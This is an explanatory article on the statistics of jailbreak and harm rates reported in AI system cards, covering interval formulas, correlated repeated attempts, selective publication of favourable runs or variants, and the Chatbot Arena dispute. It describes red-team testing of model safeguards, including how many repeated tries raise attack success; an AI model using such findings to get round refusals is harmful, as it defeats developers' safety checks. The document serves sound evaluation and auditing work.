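# Selective publication and the confidence intervals on jailbreak and harm rates

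## How a jailbreak rate gets its confidence interval

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test for jailbreaks before releasing a model. They usually publish the results in a system card, which reports the model's safety and capability tests. The common headline figure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which the tester got harmful help. A related figure, the harm rate, is the share of responses that break a stated safety policy, whether or not anyone was attacking the model. Some developers give these figures a confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance variation in the sample. Developers also choose which test run, model version and definition of harm to report, and they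 can choose after seeing the results. A standard confidence interval doesn't account for this selection.

Suppose a developer reports 4 successful jailbreaks in 200 attempts. The estimated rate is 4/200, or 2%. Readers want to know the true rate, which is the long-run share of attempts that would succeed if the tester kept making the same kind of attempts against the same model, under the same standard of harm. A second batch of 200 attempts might give 2 successes, or 7.

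The standard description of that luck is the binomial model. It treats each attempt as an independent trial with the same probability p of success, so that the probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is

C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) counts the ways to place k successes among n attempts. If the true rate is 2%, a batch of 200 gives exactly 4 successes about 20% of the time, 8 or more about 5% of the time, and none at all about 2% of the time. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, applied this model to jailbreak tests, with each harmful prompt as one trial. They calculated that 75 successes on 150 prompts leave a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. The jailbreak datasets in common use hold only 100 to 500 prompts, researchers sometimes cut them down to as few as 40, and few papers report any uncertainty.

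The "95%" describes the procedure that produces the interval. If someone repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, a sound 95% procedure would give intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of the repetitions. Statisticians call that share the coverage. One published interval, say 0.8% to 5.0%, either contains the true rate or does not, and the 95% is not the probability that it does. This matters for safety figures because the 95% is a share of all repetitions, including those with results that would have embarrassed the developer.

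### Three formulas for the same data

Write p̂ for the estimate (here 0.02), n for the number of attempts and z for 1.96, the multiplier that goes with 95%. The simplest formula, the Wald interval, takes the estimate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200), or 0.99 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.9%. The formula assumes that sampling error follows a symmetrical bell curve, which is a good approximation for large samples and rates that aren't close to 0% or 100%.

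The Wilson interval starts from candidate values of the true rate. For each candidate p it takes the standard error that would hold if p were true, √(p(1 − p)/n), and keeps p if the observed 2% lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two ends:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 4 in 200 the centre moves up to 2.9% and the half-width is 2.1 points, giving 0.8% to 5.0%.

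The Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the bell curve. Its lower end is the true rate at which 4 *or more* successes would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the rate at which 4 *or fewer* would have that probability. The result is 0.5% to 5.0%.

The Wald interval's upper limit, the one a safety reviewer cares about, is more than a percentage point lower than the others. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals include a true rate of 4.5%, but the Wald interval excludes it. The table compares the three intervals and gives their actual coverage, calculated from the binomial model for 200 independent attempts at two true rates.

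| Interval | 4 in 200 | 0 in 200 | Coverage if the true rate is 2% | Coverage if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.1% to 3.9% | 0% to 0% | 91% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0.8% to 5.0% | 0% to 1.9% | 93% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.5% to 5.0% | 0% to 1.8% | 96% | 98% |

### When the count is zero

When no jailbreak attempt succeeds, the Wald standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this on a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, where some models' error bars vanished and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

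The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for a zero count is easy to calculate by hand. The probability that 200 independent attempts all fail against a model with true jailbreak rate p is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, and setting that equal to 2.5% gives p of about 1.8%. A reported rate of 0% after 200 attempts is therefore consistent with a model that can be jailbroken about once in every 55 attempts. The same limit is about 17% after 20 attempts and 0.18% after 2,000, so a reported 0% is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

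A quicker version, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at 3/n. It is one-sided, with all of the permitted 5% error at the top, and gives 1.5% for 200 attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used the exact form for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, where zero successes put the upper limit at 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur also calculated that a model with a true rate of 0.1% would show no successes on 520 independent prompts 59% of the time, and that getting this chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or 299 if the true rate is 1%. Zero successes on a benchmark of ordinary size is therefore good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones.

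### Poor coverage near zero

Statisticians have known for decades that the Wald interval does badly at low rates. The usual textbook remedy is a rule of thumb, such as requiring at least five expected successes, which the 4 in 200 example fails. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that such rules are not enough. They computed exact coverage across many sample sizes and true rates and found that it fluctuates erratically, so a larger sample can have worse coverage than a smaller one.

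Their most relevant case has a true rate of 0.5%, which they chose with factory defects in mind but which is just as plausible for a well-defended language model. Coverage of the nominal 95% Wald interval climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one success, which make up about 15% of all samples. At 591 trials, the upper end of their interval is just above 0.5%, but at 592 it is just below, so the interval no longer contains the true rate. For any fixed number of trials, coverage falls towards zero as the true rate does, because more samples contain no successes and give the useless interval from 0 to 0. The table shows 63% coverage for 200 attempts at a true rate of 0.5% because 37% of such tests would record no jailbreaks.

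When the true rate is low and the Wald interval misses it, the interval usually falls below the true rate, which makes the model look safer than it is.

Brown and colleagues recommended the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples they found several alternatives about equally good and suggested the simplest to teach. They called Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its guarantee of at least 95% coverage makes it wider than it usually needs to be. The extra width matters less in safety work than in a classroom, and a reviewer who wants a guaranteed upper limit may reasonably accept it. The Wilson interval performs poorly in a narrow band of very low true rates. For 200 attempts the band is near 0.09%, where coverage drops to about 84%. When the interval misses in that band, it lies above the true rate, which makes the developer's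 model look easier to jailbreak than it is.

Researchers who test language models took up this literature late. In November 2024, Miller, at the developer Anthropic, wrote in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that most reports of test scores had no error bars, and recommended standard errors from the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using the bell curve for large samples. For yes-or-no scores, this gives the Wald interval. Reporting these errors was a clear improvement on reporting a score alone, and Miller's examples were mostly benchmarks with thousands of questions.

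Bowyer and colleagues replied the next year that many specialised tests are too small for intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. They repeated this with five random seeds. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% CLT interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Coverage stayed close to 95% for the Wilson interval and for a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely beforehand. With S successes in N trials, the Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. For 4 successes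 in 200 trials, it runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, the same as the Wilson interval to one decimal place.

The 92.5% is an average over true rates from 0 to 100%, most of them far from either extreme, so it overstates how well the Wald interval works for safety tests. At 100 attempts and a true rate of 2%, the binomial model gives coverage of about 87%.

### Attempts that are not independent

All three formulas assume that attempts are independent, but in jailbreak tests they often aren't. Testers seldom write 200 unrelated prompts. It takes less work to write 20 and try each one 10 times, since a language model's answers vary from one try to the next. But some prompts are much better than others at getting past a model's defences. A prompt that has worked once will probably work again, so repeating it adds less information than trying a new prompt would.

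The correlation r between two attempts at the same prompt measures how much less. Add up m attempts at one prompt, each with variance p(1 − p). The variance of the total contains m of these terms, plus m(m − 1) covariances of size r · p(1 − p), which comes to m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)r]. The bracket is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance; *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) sets out the short proof for repeated samples from a language model. Survey statisticians call the factor the design effect:

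design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information. The confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains this and credits the idea to the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

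With 20 prompts, 10 tries each and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 200 attempts therefore carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the interval should be about 1.9 times as wide. Stretching the Wald interval that far would push its lower end below zero. Using 54 in the Wilson formula gives a rough range of 0.4% to 10%, compared with 0.8% to 5.0% using 200. Kaur warns against the same shortcut with Clopper-Pearson, which needs a whole number of real independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model that lets the success rate vary between prompts.

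Once each prompt has been tried several times, only new prompts add much information. With r = 0.3, raising the tries on each of the 20 prompts from 10 to 100 brings the total to 2,000 attempts, but they are worth only about 65 independent ones. More tries on the same prompts could never raise that figure above 67.

Readers can't tell how serious the problem is from a system card that reports only "4 of 200". If the 4 successes came from four different prompts, r is close to zero and the ordinary interval is about right. If all 4 came from one prompt, the estimate of r is about one third and the standard error doubles.

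Measured correlations vary widely:

- *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, asked each question 20 times and found a correlation of 0.258, so that 2,400 responses were worth 407.
- In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions with about 45 questions built from each underlying rule, the correlation averaged 0.90. Allowing for it took the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.
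- At the low end, Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a median of 0.034 between programming tasks from the same code repository.

None of these is a jailbreak test, so they show only that a value of 0.3 is not unusual. For the 20-prompt test, a correlation of 0.034 would give an effective sample size of about 153, and a correlation of 0.90 would give 22.

Qiu also measured how clustering affects coverage on real model output. The test drew 100 mathematics problems from a collection that has many variants of each template. When every problem came from a different template, ordinary 95% intervals covered the score for the whole pool 99% of the time. When the 100 problems were 10 variants of each of 10 templates, coverage fell to 51%, because the intervals were still about 13.5 points wide while the real spread of the scores had more than tripled. Widening the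 intervals by the square root of the design effect, with r estimated from other questions, brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the designs that drew many variants from few templates.

The correction worked for scores based on single tries. When Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 tries worked, the corrected intervals on the 10-template design contained the true value only 76% of the time. Many jailbreak tests also count a harmful goal as reached if any of several tries succeeds, so a developer should check the correction on that kind of score before relying on it.

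For questions that come in related groups, Miller had already recommended clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the test's own data. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. When a question is tried several times, Miller advises averaging the results first and computing the standard error across the question averages, because pooling all the answers as if they were independent gives the wrong result. In the example, the standard error would be computed from 20 prompt averages instead of 200 attempts.

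However, the method needs many clusters, and twenty is a small number. Bowyer and colleagues ran a second simulation in which tasks differed in difficulty and each task had several questions. Neither the plain nor the clustered CLT interval reached its stated coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly reached it at every sample size. Qiu found the same weakness when resampling whole groups of problems. Coverage was 85% with 10 templates and zero when all the problems came from a single code repository, because differences between groups can't be estimated from one group. A developer with few prompts has to take r from earlier tests or write more prompts.

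The interval needs a correction for clustering if the developer means the true rate across the attacks that users might send, because the 20 prompts are only a sample of those attacks. Deployment decisions depend on this rate. If the developer means only the true rate on those 20 prompts, repeated tries at each are independent draws, and the ordinary interval is, if anything, slightly too wide.

Kaur gives a similar real case. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, reported 4 failures among 328 prompts, which gives an exact confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not report how many responses were harmful. A reader can therefore put bounds on the share of prompts that produced a failure but cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users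 encounter.

The binomial model fits human attackers even less well. If an expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts that as one trial. A second independent trial requires a different operator who starts over and shares no notes with the first.

### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

The problems discussed so far, the Wald formula at low rates and repeated tries at the same prompts, both make intervals too narrow for the data. A better formula, a design effect or more prompts will fix this. A reader who knows the counts and the layout of the test can often make the correction without the developer's help.

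An interval can also be in the wrong place if the estimate tends to fall to one side of the true rate. More data then narrows the interval around the wrong value. Suppose the true rate is 4%, but the judge that scores the responses misses half of the harmful ones, so the test records 2% on average. With 4 recorded successes in 200 attempts, the Wilson interval is 0.8% to 5.0%, which still contains the true rate. With 40 in 2,000, it narrows to between 1.5% and 2.7%, which no longer does.

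The same test can have both faults. Qiu built 40-task programming tests by picking repositories at random and then picking tasks within them. Concentrating the tasks in two repositories raised the spread of the scores from 7.1 points to 9.0. Small repositories were also as likely to be picked as large ones, which pulled the average score 3 to 4 points below its target. A design effect accounts for the added spread but does not correct the shift in the average.

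A company might run the same test twice, with 200 unrelated prompts each time, compute a correct Wilson interval for each run, and publish the run with fewer jailbreaks. Both intervals have the right width for their data, but this selection makes the published one too low on average.

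## Publishing the best of several runs or model versions

A company that runs the same jailbreak test twice and publishes the better run still has an interval with 95% coverage, but the direction of the interval's errors changes. With more than two runs, coverage also falls, by an amount that is simple to calculate.

Suppose a developer tests one unchanged model m times, with new prompts each time, and publishes the run with the lowest attack success rate (here, the share of attempts that succeed). The runs are independent and equally large, and they estimate the same true rate. A single run's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the true rate 2.5% of the time, which makes the model look safer than it is, and entirely above it another 2.5% of the time.

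The run with the lowest estimate also has the lowest interval. The published interval therefore lies wholly below the true rate if any of the m intervals does, and wholly above it only if all of them do. The chance that none lies below is 0.975ᵐ. Subtracting the chance that all lie above gives

coverage = 0.975ᵐ − 0.025ᵐ

| Runs (m) | Published interval contains the true rate | Lies wholly below it | Lies wholly above it |
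|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 95% | 4.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | almost never |
| 10 | 78% | 22% | almost never |
| 27 | 50% | 50% | almost never |

With two runs, the published interval still contains the true rate exactly 95% of the time, because 0.975² − 0.025² factors into (0.975 − 0.025) × (0.975 + 0.025), or 0.95 × 1. Unflattering misses have nearly disappeared, since both runs would have to miss in that direction, and flattering misses have nearly doubled. An auditor who checked only how often such intervals contain the true rate would find nothing wrong. A safety reviewer who relies on the upper limit faces a 4.9% chance that it is too low, instead of the nominal 2.5%.

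Larger runs don't improve the interval's coverage. If estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten falls on average 1.54 standard errors below the true rate. Making ten times as many attempts per run shrinks both that gap and the interval by a factor of about three, so coverage stays at 78%.

A team can end up publishing the best of several runs without planning to. After a bad result, it may look for a bug in the test, find one and run the test again. It has less reason to look for bugs after a good result.

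### Ten runs at a true rate of 5%

The formula assumes that every interval misses the true rate exactly 2.5% of the time on each side. Jailbreak counts are whole numbers, so the actual error rates generally differ from 2.5%, which changes the result more than one might expect.

If a model has a true jailbreak rate of 5%, a run of 200 attempts has 10 successes on average. Under the binomial model, the lowest of ten such runs averages 5.6 successes, or 2.8%, so a reader who saw only that run would estimate a jailbreak rate little more than half the true one.

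The exact Clopper-Pearson interval falls wholly below 5% less often than the formula predicts. This happens only when a run has 3 successes or fewer, which has a probability of 0.9% for a single run. For the lowest of ten runs, the probability rises to 8.7%, compared with 22% from the formula. The exact method allows at most 2.5% error on each side, and the actual error is often smaller because the number of successes must be whole. Here, the probability of 4 or fewer successes is 2.6%, slightly over 2.5%, so the interval for 4 successes has to include 5%, and its upper limit is 5.04%.

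A small change in the true rate can remove this protection. At a true rate of 5.1%, the interval for 4 successes also falls entirely below the true rate, and the chance of such a miss rises from 2.3% for one run to 21% for the lowest of ten. The protection also disappears in long runs, because each extra success changes the probabilities less. The approximate Wald interval lacks it even at a true rate of 5%. That interval falls entirely below the true rate when there are 5 or fewer successes, which happens in 6.2% of single runs and 47% of the time when the developer publishes the lowest of ten.

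Of the ten runs, the one with the lowest count by chance also looks the most precise, because at rates below one half the standard error shrinks with the estimate, which narrows the interval. With 10 successes in 200, the exact interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%, a width of 6.6 percentage points. With 5 successes, it runs from 0.8% to 5.7%, a width of 4.9 points.

### Publishing only the results that pass

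A developer can mislead readers even more with a single run by deciding whether to publish it based on the result. Suppose a company publishes a jailbreak rate only when the upper limit of the exact interval is below 5%. If the true rate is 5%, every published interval will miss it, however large the test, because the interval ends below 5%.

How much the threshold distorts the published results depends on how close the true rate is to it. With 200 attempts, a result passes if it has at most 3 successes, and the binomial model gives these figures.

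| True rate | Runs that pass and appear | Published intervals that contain the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 43% | 96% |
| 3% | 15% | 89% |
| 4% | 4% | 68% |
| 5% | 0.9% | 0% |

A model with a true rate of 2% passes often, and its published intervals contain the true rate about as often as they should. At a true rate of 4%, only one run in 25 passes, and about a third of the published intervals fall entirely below the true rate. A reader who sees a single published result of 3 successes in 200 can't tell which of these models produced it.

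Refusing to release a model until the upper limit is below 5% may be a sensible safety rule, provided the company also publishes the failed tests. If it repeats the test until the model passes, a model with a true rate of 5% will need about 110 runs on average with exact intervals, but only 16 with Wald intervals.

Threshold selection can also happen without any company intending it. If twenty developers each test a model once and only those with good results publish, the published figures are as lopsided as if one developer had hidden its bad runs.

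### When part of the improvement is real

Repeated runs of one model differ only by luck, but versions of a model, such as copies with different safety training, may really differ in safety. A developer who picks the version with the lowest measured harm rate then gets a safer model, on average, but the measured rate also tends to understate the true one. Economists call this bias the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value.

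A normal model separates the two parts. Let the versions' true rates vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and let each test add noise with standard error σ. The observed rates then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), so on average

observed rate of the chosen version = μ − d · √(τ² + σ²)

true rate of the chosen version = μ − d · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

where d is the average distance of the lowest of m draws below the mean, in standard deviations: 1.54 for ten versions and about 2.0 for 27. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the apparent improvement is real. The rest is noise, which a new test would not reproduce.

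Suppose ten versions average 5%, with true rates that vary by a standard deviation of 1 point, and the developer makes 200 attempts on each. The noise is then 1.54 points, larger than the real differences. The chosen version scores about 2.2% on average but has a true rate of about 4.2%, so only 30% of the apparent improvement is real. With 2,000 attempts per version, the chosen one scores 3.3% and has a true rate of 3.6%. More data does help here, unlike in the case of ten identical models, because it lets the developer find a version that is actually better. (The bell curve is a rough fit at rates this low, so these figures are approximate.)

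Choosing among tests does not affect a confidence interval's coverage if the developer chooses before seeing any results. A developer with ten sets of harmful prompts can pick one at random or for convenience, and the interval will contain the true rate for that set as often as it should. This holds even if the developer deliberately picks an easy set, although the interval then applies only to the rate on that set. Coverage is no longer assured if the developer runs all ten sets and chooses which one to report after seeing the results.

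### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-documented case of this kind of selection in AI involves preference scores rather than safety. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users send a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model. Higher scores are better, so selection raises published scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the one they preferred. The researchers collected about 5,900 head-to-head comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. The answers pointed to 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta then made one model public, and it ranked second on the leaderboard.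 The count shows how much opportunity Meta had to select, but the researchers couldn't see the variants' private scores, so they couldn't tell how many points Meta gained.

To estimate the possible gain, the researchers simulated developers who test several variants and keep the best. A preprint of the paper gave a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage but about 50 points for 20 variants in another, and the conference abstract gives neither figure. Both figures depend on how widely the simulated variants differ in true quality, which the researchers had to assume, so neither measures what happened on the site.

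Their experiment on the real leaderboard is firmer evidence. They submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's variance was arbitrary. It estimates that pre-release testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this effect fades towards zero as new votes arrive. It argues that any sizeable gain beyond that has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also says that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that the confidence intervals for the identical copies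 overlap.

The two sides disagree less about the arithmetic than their language suggests. Singh and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, and an upper bound of 17.7 points on the average gain from picking the best of 50 identical variants. If scores follow a bell curve, the exact average gain is 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, which is not far from the operator's 11.

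The much larger gains appear only when the variants differ in true quality. In one of the researchers' examples, true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the best of 50 variants gains about 56 points. Under the normal model above, about 91% of that gain would be real improvement, but the researchers count all of it as bias. LMArena is right on this point. The complaint about fairness still holds, because a developer with 27 tries will usually outrank an equally skilled developer with one.

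The reply about overlapping intervals does not address selective publication. Identical models should have overlapping intervals, and with these standard errors a gap of 17 points or more between their scores would still appear about one time in four. A developer who submits two copies and publishes the higher score benefits from that gap. Publishing the highest score from 27 identical copies, with 3,000 votes each, would raise the score by about 12.7 points on average. The 95% interval would extend 12.4 points on either side of the published score, so it would miss the true score about half the time, as in the table at the start of this section.

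Both sides also had a stake in the leaderboard. LMArena runs it, and several of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it. The blogger Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, quoted LMArena's first public reply: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison objected that a developer can still test dozens of variants and release the one that scored highest. He asked for a note beside each top score giving the number of variants tested and the scores of those the developer dropped.

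The version of Llama 4 that ranked so highly was also not the one Meta released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made clearer that the tested version was customised to appeal to human voters. Correcting the score for the number of variants tested could not have made it apply to the released model.

The operator, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer may still test several variants privately, see the results and withdraw a model. If the developer releases one of these variants, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the result. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

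New votes reduce the selection effect only in proportion to their share of all the votes counted. In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to call a score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. If 3,000 earlier votes stay in the average, 2,000 new ones remove only two fifths of the effect, and the 11-point gain falls to about 7. Basing the score on the new votes alone would remove the effect entirely.

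### Attack papers select upwards

Researchers who publish new jailbreak attacks have the opposite incentive to a developer. A high success rate makes an attack look important, so a team that tries ten settings will want to report the highest result. The same formula applies with the limits swapped, so the lower limit of the interval becomes the unreliable one.

The search for working prompts adds a second selection effect. Let μ be the average success rate across prompts and r the correlation between tries at the same prompt, as in the calculation of effective sample size. A prompt that has worked once will work on a new try with probability

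μ + r(1 − μ)

With μ at 2% and r at 0.3, this comes to 31%. The prompt is far better than average, but a paper that counts it as a success after one successful try records its rate as 100%. Researchers who re-ran published attacks found that success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt had to work more than once to count.

A safety reviewer has some reason to want the highest rate, because real attackers also keep whatever works. This justifies looking for the strongest attack, but not reporting that attack's luckiest result. Retesting the winning attack would give a rate that wasn't selected for being high. Readers also can't average a developer's low figure with an attack paper's high one and expect the biases to cancel, because the two figures rarely measure the same thing.

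### Repairs when the number of runs is known

If the developer discloses every run and all of them tested the same model, the best correction is to pool them. Ten runs of 200 attempts each, with 100 successes in total, give a Wilson interval of 4.1% to 6.0%. This is narrower than the interval from a typical single run, and selection no longer biases it.

Pooling makes no sense for versions that really differ. A reviewer can ask for a stricter limit instead. The usual one-sided 95% upper limit lies 1.64 standard errors above the estimate and has a 5% chance of falling below the true rate. With ten independent versions, the chance that any limit is too low stays at 5% if each one has a chance a that satisfies

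(1 − a)¹⁰ = 0.95

This makes a equal to 0.51% and raises the multiplier from 1.64 to 2.57. The ten limits are then all correct at once in 95% of repetitions, so the published one is correct at least that often, however the developer chose it. If the lowest scorer had 5 successes in 200, its exact upper limit rises from 5.2% to 6.9%.

Statisticians call this the Šidák correction. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by ten, which gives a multiplier of 2.58, and it works even if the results are correlated. For ten independent versions, the Bonferroni interval is only slightly wider than the Šidák interval.

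When a developer tests related versions on the same prompts, the results are usually correlated, since a prompt that gets past one version often gets past the next. This correlation weakens the selection effect. If ten estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the lowest one's two-sided 95% interval lies wholly below the true rate about 14% of the time, roughly the same as for the lowest of six independent runs.

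Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, derive a correction for when a developer publishes the best of k correlated private variants and says that it beats a rival. They assume the worst case, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival, and calculate how often the best of k would still show the claimed lead. The calculation holds fixed the luck that all the variants share, finds the chance that at least one exceeds the lead through its own luck, and averages that chance over the shared luck. In their examples, 27 correlated variants needed the same margin as 5 to 19 independent ones.

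The correction depends on the estimated correlation, which can be badly wrong. For five versions of one small model, Yang and Chen found a median correlation of 0.89 when they compared answers across all the questions in two tests. The correlation was only 0.46 for the headline score, which was the plain average of the two tests. The smaller test had 9% of the questions but contributed 91% of the chance variation in that average. When they treated whole subjects in the larger test as the units of sampling, instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

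A jailbreak score that gives equal weight to several categories of harm, some with few prompts, has the same difficulty. A reviewer who doesn't trust the developer's estimate of the correlation can use the Bonferroni correction, which doesn't require one. Yang and Chen show that a reviewer who does use a correlation should use the lowest one between any two versions. The average correlation could be high even if one version differs from many near-copies, and that version gives the developer a separate chance at a lucky score.

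Their guarantee also requires the set of versions to be fixed in advance. If a developer tests a model, patches the weaknesses found and tests again on the same prompts, each new version has been fitted to the earlier results, and adjusting for the number of versions doesn't correct for that.

Conditional inference uses the losing results more directly. It takes as given that this version came out lowest, and asks which true rates are plausible once that is taken into account. In the normal model with independent results, let x₁ be the lowest estimate and x₂ the second lowest. Since x₁ had to fall below x₂ to be published, its distribution is a bell curve cut off at x₂. The one-sided 95% upper limit U solves

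Φ((x₁ − U)/σ) / Φ((x₂ − U)/σ) = 0.05

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. With an estimate of 2.5% and a standard error fixed at 1.54 points, the uncorrected limit is 5.0%. If the second-lowest version scored 6.5%, the limit barely moves, to 5.2%, because the winner didn't need luck to come first. If it scored 3%, a single extra success in 200, the limit jumps to about 17%. Close races are common among versions of one model, so this method will often give a limit too high to be useful. It also needs the second-lowest score, which a developer who publishes only the winner has withheld.

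The simplest fix is to choose a version and then test it again on new data. The choice can't depend on results that don't exist yet, so an ordinary confidence interval from the new test keeps its stated coverage, no matter how many versions there were or how the developer chose among them. In the earlier example, the chosen version scored 2.2% but had a true rate of 4.2%. A retest with 600 attempts would produce about 25 successes and a Wilson interval of 2.8% to 6.1%. The ten original tests used 2,000 attempts in total, so the retest adds 30% more.

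The new data should include new prompts. In a test with 20 prompts, 10 tries at each and the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, about four fifths of the variance in the measured rate comes from the choice of prompts. Some prompts may favor the winning version by chance, and a retest with the same prompts would repeat that advantage.

When data are scarce, a developer may want to use the same pool of questions for both choosing and testing. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this when searching for the best prompt or configuration for a model. The developer fixes a shortlist of candidates, then takes a pool of questions that played no part in the search and splits it many times. Each split uses one part of the pool to weight the candidates and the other to score them. The final estimate averages over the splits, and its interval accounts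 for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores. In experiments with eleven models, the winner's score on the data used to pick it was often too optimistic, and reporting that score could change the conclusion about whether the search had improved on the default settings.

The weights in the main experiments were so even that a candidate scoring 10 points higher got only about 11% more weight. The result is therefore close to an average over the shortlist, but a safety reviewer needs the rate for the one version the public will use. Zhang and colleagues could give high scorers more weight, but their proof requires further conditions to cover picking the top scorer alone. Retesting the released version separately avoids this problem.

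A retest protects the confidence interval from selection bias only if the developer publishes it whatever the result. A developer who can discard a disappointing retest and run another is again publishing the best of several runs, so the rules for requiring a retest matter as much as the statistics.

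## Choosing how a rate is defined and judged

A developer who retests the released version and publishes the result, whatever it is, avoids selecting a rate that was low by luck. But the developer still decides what the rate measures: how many tries the tester gets, which prompts are included, who or what judges the responses, how the model is set up, whether outer safeguards are running, and how to average over different kinds of harm. With two reasonable options for each of these six choices, one model has 64 different jailbreak rates, and the developer could report a sound 95% interval for any of them.

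Choosing a convenient definition can change the reported rate much more than picking the best of several runs. The lowest of ten runs is usually only a standard error or two below the true rate, but the true rates under two definitions can differ by tens of percentage points.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate means little unless the tester defines what counts as success, which harmful goals the test represents, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They liken a flaw often found in published comparisons of jailbreak rates to preferring a new medical treatment because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

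### How many tries

If each try at a harmful goal has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one try, about 10% for 10 tries and 63% for 100. A developer can therefore correctly report 1% for one try while an attacker correctly reports 63% for 100 tries on the same model.

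Readers can't use the formula to convert one figure into the other, because goals differ in difficulty. If the 1% average comes from one goal in a hundred where every try succeeds and 99 where none do, a hundred tries per goal still succeed on only 1% of goals. If tries at the same goal have a correlation of 0.3, as in earlier examples, a beta-binomial model puts that share at about 9%.

Real results flatten in the same way. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that one kind of attack on Claude Opus 4.6, run without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, eight would have reached 79%.

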